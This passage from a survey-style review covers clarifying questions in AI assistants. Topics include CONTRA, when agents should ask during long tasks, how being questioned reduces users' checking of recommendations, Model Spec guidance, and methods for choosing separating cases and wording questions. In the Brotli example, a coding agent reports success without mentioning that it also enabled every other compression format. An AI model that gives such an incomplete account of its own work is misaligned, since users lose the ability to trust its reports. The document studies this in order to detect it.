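| CONTRA | Questions pass the checks above | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

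CONTRA had the highest F1 with all four models, though not always the highest precision. A model can achieve high precision by asking very few questions. GPT-5.5 with direct prompting had a precision of 59.3%, compared with 50.2% for CONTRA, but it asked only 15.1% of the listed questions, while CONTRA asked 36.7%.

Much of the improvement came from the last step, adaptive selection. The questions that survived all three checks included half of those on the benchmark's lists, but only 21.6% of the surviving questions matched a listed one. Adaptive selection raised precision to 45.4% but lowered recall to 38.0%, partly because of the five-question limit.

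Fang and colleagues removed each part in turn, using GPT-5-mini, to see what it contributed. Behavioural verification raised precision from 28.0% to 36.2% and F1 from 32.6% to 35.4%, but it lowered recall from 38.9% to 34.6%, so it removed some questions that the assistant should have asked. By a rough calculation from these figures, an assistant without the check asks about ten more questions for each additional listed question it finds. With the calendar's figures for p, q and c, leaving the check out would be worthwhile only if a mistake wasted more than 50 minutes.

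The check shows that the two answers lead to different behaviour somewhere, which means a wrong guess could matter. It doesn't estimate how likely each answer is or how much harm the wrong one would do, so a question about an input that users will never enter can pass as easily as one about the program's main purpose.

CONTRA improved the questions much more than the final programs. With GPT-5.5, it asked more than twice as many of the listed questions as direct prompting, but the share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. The models may have already guessed most of the open points correctly, or they may have failed for reasons that no answer could fix. Either way, the extra questions prevented few failures on these tasks, and a benchmark that rewards an assistant for asking every listed question may encourage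 it to ask some that aren't worth the user's time.

Fang and colleagues also compared CONTRA with Claude Code and OpenHands, two tools that let a model work on code as an agent. All three ran on the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. CONTRA asked the most of the listed questions, but still only 20.7%, compared with 6.3% for Claude Code and 8.4% for OpenHands. Claude Code had slightly higher precision (20.9%) than CONTRA (19.1%), and OpenHands had the lowest (14.3%). On the fully specified tasks, CONTRA and Claude Code each asked something 5% of the time, and OpenHands did so 32.5% of the time. The results suggest that the surrounding software affects how often a model asks, but they don't show how Claude Code behaves with Anthropic's own models.

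Writing six programs for every question takes a lot of computation. A variant called CONTRA-Flash uses less by selecting a question first and running the checks only on that one, which cut the number of questions checked by 66% to 96%. F1 changed by less than two points for three of the models, but fell from 50.5% to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### When to ask during a long task

A calendar assistant finishes in a few steps, but an agent that repairs software or compiles a report may take dozens. In a longer task, the value of the user's answer also depends on when it arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that works for 30 actions on a table organized by calendar quarter before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters.

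They express this as an upper bound. If V(0) is the initial value of a piece of information and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on it, then its value at time t is at most V(0) × (1 − C(t)). Information about the goal should lose value quickly because it affects nearly everything the agent does. The value of knowing which data to use should fall more slowly, since this affects fewer steps and the agent may find some of the information by exploring.

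To test this, Gulati and colleagues removed information from task descriptions and supplied it later, once the agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% as many actions as it needed with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask for the information. It came in a user message along the lines of "By the way, I should have mentioned". The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on MCP-Atlas (short tasks that use software tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (real code repairs).

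| Missing information | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Data, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Data, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

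On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after 10% of the work was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, and learning it after 70% didn't help. On SWE-Bench Pro, an agent that learned the goal or the data source after 90% of the work still did clearly better than one that never learned it, so the figures don't support Gulati and colleagues' general conclusion that clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. Each result covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences may be chance. A third benchmark, which simulates office work, showed little because agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions.

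The results favour asking early, but an agent can ask too early. The assistant can't know whether next week contains a mixed meeting until it opens the calendar. Looking at the calendar doesn't commit the user to anything, so the best time to ask is after the assistant has looked and before it sends the first cancellation notice, which would commit the user.

On their own, the models asked questions late or not at all. In 300 sessions of simulated office work where they could ask a simulated user, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but completed fewer tasks (3% compared with 11%). Newer models have replaced all three and may behave differently.

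Some questions can wait until the work is finished, as long as nothing depends on that work yet. Fang and colleagues built a version of CONTRA for Claude Code that lists the decisions an agent made on the user's behalf. In their demonstration, a user asks for Brotli support in a Python library. Brotli is a compression format. The agent reports success without mentioning that it also enabled every other format that a supporting package could detect. The tool flags this and shows a test on which the two versions behave differently. It ranks decisions partly by how widely they apply and whether the user can reverse them, which is closer to weighing consequences than CONTRA's original checks are.

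Across 40 small changes to existing Python projects, the tool listed 262 decisions, and 116 of them (44%) were missing from the agent's own report and came only from the tool's independent review of the code. Reviewing a list afterwards interrupts people less than answering questions during the work, but it works better for code than for cancellation notices, which the user can't take back.

### How people react to being asked

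The burden of a question includes more than the time it takes to answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do after an assistant asks them a question. It cites product documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that assistants increasingly ask before answering.

The study's 180 participants each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a dinner. Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement. Half received a recommendation immediately. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, each on a different part of the decision, and then received a recommendation that followed their answers. One of the three recommendations was correct, and the other two each broke one of the stated requirements. For the lock, the assistant might ask whether the participant wanted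 to install it personally, then recommend a lock that fit the answer but took two weeks to arrive, although the instructions required installation within a week.

People liked being asked questions. They rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. They were more satisfied with the assistant than people it hadn't questioned (5.3 compared with 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and felt that it understood them better. They also requested changes based on personal preference less often (in 11% of cases compared with 19%), which is what the questions are supposed to achieve.

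But the group that had answered questions also checked the recommendations less. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each one, compared with 81 seconds for the other group, and accepted 60% unchanged, compared with 46%. When a recommendation contained a mistake, they accepted it unchanged 52% of the time, compared with 39%. They also pointed out the mistake less often (30% compared with 38%), though that difference could be due to chance.

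The effect was strongest in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake in one of those parts and 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. They pointed out 23% of the mistakes in the parts it had asked about and 37% of the others. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once someone has answered a question about installation, that topic feels settled. Another explanation is that a recommendation looks carefully chosen when it matches a stated preference. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

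Every faulty recommendation still followed the participants' answers, so the study doesn't show how people react when an assistant asks a question and then ignores the answer. Zheng and colleagues expressly leave that open. People might easily notice such a mistake because they have just said what they want. They might also miss it because they assume the assistant was listening. That would fit the study's finding that participants pointed out fewer mistakes in the parts the assistant had asked about.

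Participants didn't have to live with their choices, and they responded to descriptions of choices rather than to separating cases. Still, the 1 minute counted against asking in the calendar example is probably too low, because it leaves out mistakes the user would have caught if the assistant hadn't asked. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should do extra checks on the parts it asked about. If the calendar user had also said never to cancel a meeting with the auditors, the assistant should check who is coming on Tuesday before acting on "cancel it".

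### Guidance from developers

The guidance on agents in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, leaves the decision about when to ask to the agent's judgement and sets no numerical threshold. The October 2025 version says an agent should consider which of its actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). Its example is an assistant that deletes all the files when asked to "clean up my desktop". An action is sensitive in this sense when a wrong assumption would make it harmful, so the guidance resembles the cost calculation.

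OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new version says that the model should cover all the possibilities when a question is ambiguous, if it can. The model should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with people when it expects they might not endorse their own request on reflection.

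The new version also limits how far a model should rely on its own predictions. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to consequences they have overlooked, but not to treat a predicted decision as one the user has already made. The example is someone who might later regret sending an angry email, but the passage also fits a calendar user who never considered Tuesday. Under the cost calculation, the assistant could act without asking once it was 85% sure what that user would say, but the passage is a reason to show them the meeting first.

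OpenAI's Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and actual behaviour may differ. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

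## Choosing a case on which the readings differ

Next week's calendar contains only one mixed meeting, so the assistant has to ask about that one. An instruction that applies all year might cover a hundred mixed meetings, and two regular expressions can differ on infinitely many strings. When there are many cases, the assistant has to choose one, and some reveal much more than others about what the user wants.

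### When software can compute the difference

In the simplest situation, a reading either accepts or rejects each case, so we can treat it as the set of cases it accepts. A separating case is in one reading's set but not the other's. If the sets contain the meetings to cancel, for example, the mixed meetings are in B's set but not in A's. If the two sets are identical, the readings are equivalent and there is nothing to ask.

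PICK, the tool that Prasad and colleagues built for checking regular expressions, finds its strings this way. The method works for any formal language with these properties:

- The language is closed under negation and intersection. If it can express A and B, it can also express "accepted by A and not by B".
- Software can determine whether two expressions accept exactly the same cases.
- Software can produce actual examples from a set in a reasonable time.

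Regular expressions have all three properties, and so does linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events, such as "whenever the red light is on, the blue light comes on then or later". Access-control policies have them too if the software considers only a limited number of people and documents. SQL, the standard language for database queries, does not have all three, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of queries whether one always returns everything the other does.

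PICK first groups candidates that accept the same strings. It then finds two strings that distinguish the remaining candidates and asks the user to accept or reject each one. If the user accepts a string, every candidate that matches it gets a vote in favour and every other candidate gets a vote against. If the user rejects a string, the candidates that match it get a vote against, but the others get no vote, so a candidate can't win merely because the user rejected strings that the others match. PICK drops a candidate after two votes against it and repeats with new strings.

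In one example, the user wants a regular expression for Unix file paths, and a model has written four candidates, R1 to R4. The table shows each candidate's votes for and against after each decision.

| String | Decision | Candidates that match | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /a/a | Accept | R1, R4 | 1–0 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1–0 |
| ../a/ | Accept | R2, R4 | 1–1 | 1–1 | 0–2 (out) | 2–0 |
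| /a | Accept | R1, R4 | 2–1 | 1–2 (out) | 0–3 | 3–0 |
| // | Reject | R1 | 2–2 (out) | 1–2 | 0–3 | 3–0 |

Only R4 remains, so PICK selects it. PICK keeps counting votes for dropped candidates because the user can change an earlier decision, which may bring one back.

The first two strings would have been enough if people never made mistakes. R1 and R4 match "/a/a", while R2 and R4 match "../a/", so only R4 fits both of the user's decisions. The second pair of strings protects against a mistake in those decisions.

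### Finding the right place for a new rule

*LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to computer networks. A router checks each route against an ordered list of rules and follows the first rule that matches. An engineer can describe a new rule clearly in English without saying where it belongs in the list. In the paper's example, the new rule permits certain routes, but existing rules deny some of them. The router will permit those routes if the new rule goes at the top of the list and deny them if it goes at the bottom.

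The tool Clarify computes a route that the two versions would treat differently. It shows the engineer this route with both results, and the engineer picks a result. Clarify found many such routes in this example, but one was enough to decide between the two positions.

When a new rule has more than two possible positions, the procedure is a binary search. Clarify would collect the existing rules that overlap with the new one, then repeatedly ask about the middle rule and discard half the list. If the new rule overlapped with 100 others, seven answers would determine its position. However, one wrong answer would discard the half that contains the right position, and later questions couldn't recover it. The prototype avoids most of this because it can only insert rules at the top or the bottom.

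Overlaps are common enough to matter. Mondal and colleagues examined 237 access-control lists from a large cloud provider and found overlapping rules in 69 of them. Of those 69, 48 had more than 20 overlaps each. They tested Clarify only on a small made-up network with three routers, where the user had to answer 17 questions.

### What examples cannot settle

A case that separates two candidate readings doesn't rule out others that nobody has written down. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) shows that some formulas in linear temporal logic have so many close alternatives that no finite set of examples can exclude them all.

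Suppose a user wants every client to get a reply eventually. The user accepts examples where the reply comes after 1, 5 and 30 days, and rejects one where it never comes. These answers also fit the rule "reply within 30 days". Accepting an example with a reply after 40 days would exclude that rule, but not "reply within 40 days", and so on. Accepting a pattern such as "any number of days without a reply, then a reply" would exclude every such deadline at once. But a pattern is not a concrete case, and asking about one is closer to describing the choice to the user.

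An assistant can avoid the problem by considering only a limited set of rules. Roy and Huang (2026) do this in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* by limiting the length of the formula. One of their examples is a robot that has to deliver each object before it picks up another. At one point, their software compares this rule with a weaker one that only requires a delivery some time after each pickup. It shows the user the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver", and the user rejects it, which excludes the weaker rule.

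The software identified all 36 rules in Roy and Huang's tests. When the sequences didn't have to be possible in any particular environment, it asked about an average of 6.2 sequences, plus ten random ones at the start. The tests were a best case, because the user was simulated by a program that never made mistakes, and the length limit was set just above the length of the target rule. A real assistant would have to set the limit without this information, and a limit that was too low would exclude the intended rule from the candidates.

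### Scenarios that a specification implies

The methods above compare candidates, but requirements engineers can also find revealing cases from a single specification. They often describe a system through scenarios, each showing the messages its parts exchange in one situation. In 2004, Sebastian Uchitel, Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee described a method for finding *implied scenarios*, sequences of messages that the parts can produce together even though the specification doesn't include them.

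In one example, a sensor stores a boiler's pressure readings in a database, and a control unit looks them up and adjusts the boiler. In every written scenario, the sensor stores a new reading before the control unit looks one up. But the control unit can't detect when the sensor stores a reading, and the database can't detect a restart. After a restart, the control unit may therefore act on a reading from before the shutdown. An engineer shows this scenario to the people who commissioned the system. They either accept it as a legitimate scenario that the specification was missing, or reject it, in which case the specification needs a new constraint.

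In 2005, Christophe Damas, Bernard Lambeau, Pierre Dupont and Axel van Lamsweerde put such questions directly to a system's future users. Their software builds a general model of the system from a few example scenarios. Each generalization allows sequences of events that nobody has mentioned, and the software asks the user whether some of these are acceptable. For a train, it might ask whether the doors may open after an alarm while the train is still moving. If the user rejects a sequence, the software undoes that generalization and keeps the sequence as a counterexample.

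An assistant could use the same approach when it has found only one reading. If all its samples follow reading B, it can't find Tuesday's meeting by comparing them. But it can work out everything B would cancel and look for surprises, such as a forty-person staff meeting that would be cancelled because one consultant is invited. Recognising which consequences would surprise the user is difficult, since even a correct reading has many that the user never mentioned.

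### Choosing among many readings

With more than two readings, a case may separate some of them and leave others together. *Information gain* measures how much an answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty about the intended reading. If the assistant gives each reading r a probability P(r), its uncertainty in bits is the entropy

H(R) = −Σ P(r) log₂ P(r).

The information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

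gain = H(R) − Σ P(a) H(R | a),

where the sum covers the possible answers a.

Suppose there are eight equally likely readings, so the entropy is 3 bits, and that the user's answers are always right. If four readings accept a case and four reject it, either answer leaves four readings, or 2 bits, so the gain is 1 bit. If only one reading accepts the case, the answer has a one in eight chance of identifying the intended reading and otherwise leaves seven, for an average gain of 0.54 bits. The assistant should therefore prefer cases that split the readings evenly. Three such cases can identify one reading out of eight. PICK's first two strings each split the four candidates evenly, so two correct answers would have been enough.

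The idea of choosing questions this way is much older than language models. In Bayesian experimental design, a researcher chooses the experiment that should reveal the most about an unknown quantity. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) applies this to clarifying questions by treating the question as an experiment and the user's answer as its result.

*Query by committee*, a method from the early 1990s, is useful when there are too many candidates to list. The learner keeps a few models that all fit the labels it has received and asks a person to label an input when the models disagree about it. ClarifyGPT similarly looks for ambiguity by running several programs on the same inputs. Most research before query by committee had the learner construct its own inputs, as Freund, Seung and colleagues point out in their analysis of learning from queries.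 Query by committee instead selects from existing inputs, so the person sees only real examples.

### How much careful selection gains

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested selection by information gain on programming problems. A model wrote five possible questions, each a test for the program. Their software ran a sample of candidate programs on each test and asked the question that split the programs most evenly. In one version, the answer accepted or rejected a proposed result, and in the other it gave the correct result for an input. The table compares the share of programs that were correct after four questions with the share when the software asked whatever question the model wrote first.

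| Problems | Model | Type of answer | Model's first question | Selected question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-3.5-turbo | Accept or reject | 70.8% | 85.6% |
| HumanEval | GPT-3.5-turbo | Supply the result | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| HumanEval | GPT-4o-mini | Accept or reject | 79.6% | 81.5% |
| HumanEval | GPT-4o-mini | Supply the result | 83.5% | 83.8% |
| APPS (harder) | GPT-3.5-turbo | Accept or reject | 62.4% | 71.3% |
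| APPS (harder) | GPT-3.5-turbo | Supply the result | 69.7% | 77.3% |
| APPS (harder) | GPT-4o-mini | Accept or reject | 62.9% | 75.3% |
| APPS (harder) | GPT-4o-mini | Supply the result | 75.1% | 87.2% |

Selection helped in every row of the results table. Kobalczyk and colleagues report that it helped the more capable model, GPT-4o-mini, less, but that is true only on HumanEval. On the harder problems, GPT-4o-mini gained about 12 points and GPT-3.5-turbo gained 8 or 9. Both models are old, and newer ones may write better questions without help.

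The software treated all the sampled candidates as equally likely, rather than weighting them by the probabilities a language model assigns to what it writes. Such weighting made guesses worse when Kobalczyk and colleagues had models identify an animal through yes-or-no questions. After ten questions, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 4.1 out of 10 with the weights and 6.2 without them. A model that gives one reading a much higher probability than the others will choose questions that suit that reading, which doesn't help a user who wants another one.

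Roy and Huang found a much smaller benefit. They tried several orders for comparing candidates, including one that prioritized sequences that split the candidates evenly. When the software ran until it had compared all the candidates, this order reduced the average number of sequences only from 16.2 to 15.7. The first ten sequences were random, so the order reduced the number of remaining sequences by about 8%.

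The two results probably differ because every sequence Roy and Huang's software selects separates at least two candidates. The first test a model generates may separate none, in which case the answer rules nothing out. Most of the benefit may therefore come from asking about a case that separates any candidates at all, and less from finding the most even split. Prasad and colleagues made a similar judgement when they designed PICK, which searches for good strings for about a second and then uses what it has found. They limited the search because users lose patience if they have to wait, and because people's answers are too unreliable to justify finding the perfect string.

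### Informative cases that are hard to answer

The calculation so far assumes that the user's answers are always right. But some cases may be much harder to judge than others, and the cases that split the candidates most evenly can be among the hardest.

*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes how Kevin Lang and Eric Baum tried in 1992 to teach a neural network to recognise handwritten digits. The learning algorithm constructed its own images and asked people which digit they showed. To find the boundary between two digits, it typically asked about a blur halfway between them, such as one between a "5" and a "7". People's answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed. The algorithm had the most to learn from these blurs, but people had no settled opinion about them.

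*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) describes the same problem in robotics. A household robot needs to know how fast its user wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would rule out half of the possible speeds, but the user can't see the difference. Asking about 2 and 8 metres per second would also split the range at 5, assuming that people choose the option closer to the speed they want, and nearly everyone could answer.

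An older method for choosing the robot's questions, called volume removal, doesn't distinguish between these two questions. It favors questions whose answers are hard to predict, whether because the robot doesn't know what the user wants or because the user is guessing. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, by this measure, a question that offers the same movement twice scores at least as well as any other.

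Information gain avoids this mistake if the calculation includes the user's errors. The formula above is equivalent to

gain = H(answer) − H(answer | intended reading).

The first term is the assistant's uncertainty about what the user will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew which reading the user wanted, which comes from the user's hesitation and mistakes. A good question has a high first term and a low second one. Bıyık and colleagues found that a robot learned faster with this measure than with volume removal, and people reported that its questions were easier to answer.

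Errors matter more than one might expect. If a yes-or-no question is about two equally likely readings, and the user is equally likely to make a mistake under either one, the first term is 1 bit. If the user answers correctly with probability q, the second term is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

| Answers that are right | Uncertainty from the user's errors | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |
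| 88.5% | 0.515 bits | 0.485 bits |
| 64.1% | 0.942 bits | 0.058 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

An answer that is right 88.5% of the time provides about eight times as much information as one that is right 64.1% of the time. The assistant would need at least nine of the less reliable answers, with independent errors, to match one of the more reliable ones. Asking the same question nine times wouldn't make the errors independent, because someone who misjudges a case will often misjudge it the same way again. Angluin and colleagues call such errors *persistent*.

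An uneven split can therefore be more informative than an even one. With eight equally likely readings, a case that splits them four to four but that people judge correctly only 64.1% of the time provides 0.058 bits of information. A case that only one reading accepts, but that people judge correctly 88.5% of the time, provides 0.229 bits.

Information gain differs from the value of a question. In the earlier calendar calculation, an answer that was right 64% of the time couldn't change which reading the assistant should follow, yet it would provide about 0.05 bits. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question from its information gain, and have the robot stop asking when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty. Their rule limits the number of questions, but someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth. The calendar calculation avoids this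 conversion by measuring everything in minutes.

An assistant also has to estimate how reliably people will answer. *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) describes a system for tasks such as medical diagnosis, in which a language model rates each possible answer as likely, neutral or unlikely under each possibility. The system converts these ratings into probabilities and asks the question with the highest information gain. Its accuracy was 14.6% to 38.5% higher than that of the other methods on three sets of problems. But the system also keeps track of earlier answers and adds new possibilities during the conversation, so these gains don't show how well the model predicted people's mistakes.

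Another option is to let people decline to answer. Angluin and colleagues argue that if a person can't tell whether a blur is a "5" or a "7", it doesn't matter how the finished program classifies it. PICK has an "unsure" button that doesn't count for or against any candidate. The argument works less well for the calendar, because a user may be unsure about Tuesday's meeting because they haven't decided yet, and the assistant still has to cancel or keep it.

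### Four tests for a good case

These considerations suggest that an assistant should show a case only if it passes four tests. The case should give different results under the two readings, introduce no other difference that matters, be realistic and be small.

The assistant can check whether a case separates the two readings by running both candidates on it and comparing the results, as Mitsui's method does. The user also has to be able to see the difference. Prasad and colleagues illustrate this with dates. The string "10-10-2012" may distinguish candidate expressions well, for instance if some of them require slashes instead of hyphens. But it looks the same whether the day or the month comes first, so accepting it doesn't show which order the user wants. "22-04-2012" may separate fewer candidates, but the user can see that the day comes first because there is no month 22. PICK prompts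 the language model for strings like this one and adds them to those it computes.

A case *differs in nothing else that matters* if the user has no reason to accept or reject it other than the point in question. Tuesday's meeting fails this test if the client is unusually important. If the calendar has several mixed meetings, the assistant should choose the most ordinary one. It could also show two that differ only in who the client is. PICK shows its strings in pairs partly because research on learning suggests that people notice a feature more easily when they see two contrasting examples side by side. But PICK doesn't ensure that the two strings differ in only one feature.

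A *realistic* case is one that could occur. Roy and Huang's software can limit its questions to sequences possible in a given environment. One of their environments is a simulated taxi, which can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up. The rules "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver the passenger" are different formulas, but any possible journey that satisfies one also satisfies the other, so the software doesn't ask about them. A calendar assistant can easily meet this requirement by using meetings already in the calendar.

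A *small* case gives the user little to read or work out. An access-control policy may run to hundreds of lines, but a case is always a single request, such as a student asking to view a grade. Cases for database queries can be much larger, because the user may have to compare a long table of results with the data behind it. Roy and Huang's software looks for the shortest sequence on which two rules differ, and a calendar assistant could similarly prefer a meeting with three people to one with forty.

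The tests can conflict, especially the last two, because the shortest case that separates two readings is often one that rarely occurs. The regular expressions a* and a+ both match any string of one or more a's, but a* also matches the empty string, and that is the only string on which they differ. A user who has never thought about empty strings may find a question about them odd, so the assistant has to either ask it anyway or decide that the difference is too unimportant to mention.

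## Putting the case to the person

The assistant has settled on Tuesday's meeting but still has to decide what to ask about it. It could ask several questions, which differ in how much work they leave to the user and in what the assistant can learn from the answer.

### Four forms of the question

| Form | How the assistant would put it |
|---|---|
| Supply the result | "On Tuesday you're meeting two colleagues and a client. What should I do with that meeting?" |
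| Accept or reject a result | "I would cancel Tuesday's meeting with two colleagues and a client. Is that right?" |
| Choose between results | "Here is your Tuesday with that meeting cancelled, and here it is with the meeting kept. Which do you want?" |
| Pick a described choice | "If a meeting includes both colleagues and outsiders, should I cancel it or keep it?" |

For a single meeting, the first three take about equally little effort, because the user can answer in a word or two. They differ more when the result is long. Suppose the assistant asks about a whole week of twenty meetings, of which reading A cancels six and reading B cancels seven. To supply the result, the user would have to go through all twenty and mark the ones to cancel. To accept or reject a result, they would check one list of cancellations. To choose between results, they would compare two lists, and the assistant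 could highlight the one line that differs.

Questions that take more work to answer can also reveal more. Suppose the user wants to keep Tuesday's meeting but without the client. A user asked to supply the result will probably say so. If the assistant proposes cancelling and the user answers "no", it learns only that cancelling is wrong. If it offers "cancelled" and "kept", the user picks "kept" and the client still comes. In seven of eight comparisons in the programming tests by Kobalczyk and colleagues, supplying a result led to more correct programs than accepting or rejecting a proposed one.

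People often use the accept-or-reject form with each other after acting on a guess. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations from a building task in the game Minecraft, where an "architect" sees the target structure and tells a "builder" which blocks to place. The conversations contained 218 questions asking for confirmation and 182 asking for clarification. Builders commonly placed the blocks first and then asked a question such as "like that?"

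None of the language models that Madge and colleagues tested did this, but their prompt told the models to include a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, which encourages asking first. The models were also small or are now old. Acting first suits a game where blocks are easy to remove, though one builder copied a shape to the wrong place and had to redo a lot of work. A calendar assistant can get the same benefit by preparing the cancellations and showing them before sending anything.

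### How Socrates builds its options

Socrates, the tool by Barnaby and colleagues, automates the described choice. It starts with a set of candidate programs that all fit the user's first examples, and it builds each question as follows:

1. For each pair of candidates, Socrates computes conditions on the input that guarantee different outputs.
2. It combines some of these into a single condition that separates as many pairs as possible while staying short.
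3. It works out what each candidate does under that condition and groups the ones that do the same thing. If this produces too many groups, it merges them into at most four of roughly equal size.
4. For each group, it finds the shortest description of the output that fits every candidate in the group and none outside it.
5. GPT-4o translates the condition and the descriptions into English.
6. Socrates discards every candidate that contradicts the user's answer and starts again, until all the remaining candidates behave identically.

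In one of the paper's examples, three programs add a column to a table with the sum of its first two columns. Before adding it, one program removes rows with a negative number in the first column, and another removes rows with a zero there. The third keeps every row. Socrates presents a table with two rows, one starting with −1 and the other with 0, and the user can answer that the output has two rows, one row starting with 0, or one row starting with −1. The options don't mention the sums, because all three programs compute them.

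Socrates scores a question by the share of candidates that any answer is sure to remove:

power = 1 − (candidates in the largest group ÷ all candidates).

In the table example, each group contains one of three candidates, so the power is 2/3. A question with four options can reach 3/4, while a yes-or-no question can't exceed 1/2. With 64 candidates, three answers could be enough if every question split them evenly into four groups, whereas yes-or-no questions would take six.

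But a condition that separates many candidates may be hard to read. Socrates therefore looks for the question with the highest value of

power − λ × complexity,

where complexity is the number of separate facts in the condition and the options, and λ determines how heavily it counts. Searching for the best condition and options together would take too long, so Socrates picks the condition first, using the number of pairs it separates as the measure of power.

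Barnaby and colleagues illustrate this with three programs. One brightens brown-haired faces, another brightens smiling faces, and the third brightens faces above a guitar. Socrates could ask about a brown-haired face that isn't smiling, next to an object that isn't a guitar, or about a smiling blonde face above a guitar. Both questions separate the same number of pairs of programs, but the first uses four facts and the second five, so Socrates picks the first. Many people would probably find the second easier to picture, which suggests that the number of facts is only a rough measure of difficulty.

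An AI that asks simpler questions has to ask more of them. When Barnaby and colleagues had Socrates use any condition that separated two candidates, instead of searching for the best condition, the conditions were a third shorter but Socrates asked twice as many questions.

In tests on 157 tasks involving tables, nested data in the JSON format, and images, Socrates found the intended program every time. Two tools that ask for the correct output of a chosen input found it in about 77% of the table and JSON tasks, and another found it in 85.5% of the image tasks. The gap is weak evidence about the form of the question, since software answered every tool's questions correctly. The other tools failed mostly because they drew their questions from a fixed set of inputs. Once the remaining candidate programs agreed on all of those, the tools returned one at random, which could still be wrong on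 other inputs.

### Choosing a result and producing one

Barnaby and colleagues also tested how well people answer. Eighteen computer science students each worked on tasks from three of the four domains. For each task, they had two minutes to study a short description and an example input with its output, and then they answered the tool's questions. In each domain, they used Socrates for one task and an older tool for another. The older tool showed them an input, and they had to produce the output.

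| Domain | Right when choosing | Right when producing | Time to choose | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 s | 98.8 s |
| JSON data | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 s | 70.5 s |
| Image editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 s | 38.6 s |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 s | 21.2 s |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 s | 55.9 s |

The overall difference in accuracy is too large to be explained by chance. The difference in time was statistically significant only for tables, where people who had to produce the output typed it cell by cell.

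This may not be evidence for general descriptions over concrete cases, because the older tools differed from Socrates in two ways. They showed a concrete input, and they made people produce the output themselves. The mistakes that Barnaby and colleagues describe suggest that producing the output caused much of the difficulty. One student, counting the messages each address had received, wrote 2 instead of 3. In an image task, students had to select any bicycle below a person. The right one was small, out of focus and partly hidden, and one student selected nothing while another selected two wrong objects. These students may well have understood the task but made a mistake while carrying it out.

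In a JSON task, a student left out an entry with no identification number, but the intended program kept the entry and marked the number as missing. The part of the task description that Barnaby and colleagues print doesn't cover missing numbers. The student may have made a careless mistake or followed a different, reasonable reading. We can't tell which from the study, because the students had no intentions of their own and Barnaby and colleagues marked their answers against a program the students hadn't seen.

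Some of Socrates' questions, including the one about Alice's imaginary photo, are also close to separating cases. The question about a table starting with −1 and 0 leaves only the second column open. These questions are easier than a crowd photo partly because they contain so little, and a small concrete case would have the same advantage. The study is therefore much clearer evidence for choosing an answer over producing one than for general descriptions over concrete cases. Testing the second comparison would require another group of students who saw the same inputs as the older tools' users but chose between finished outputs.

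The earlier calendar calculation took its 64% accuracy figure from this study. That is pessimistic for the question about Tuesday's meeting, because the user doesn't have to type a table or search a photo. The calculation also counted every wrong answer as support for the other reading. But a table with a miscounted 2 probably matches no candidate, so a tool could notice the mistake and ask again.

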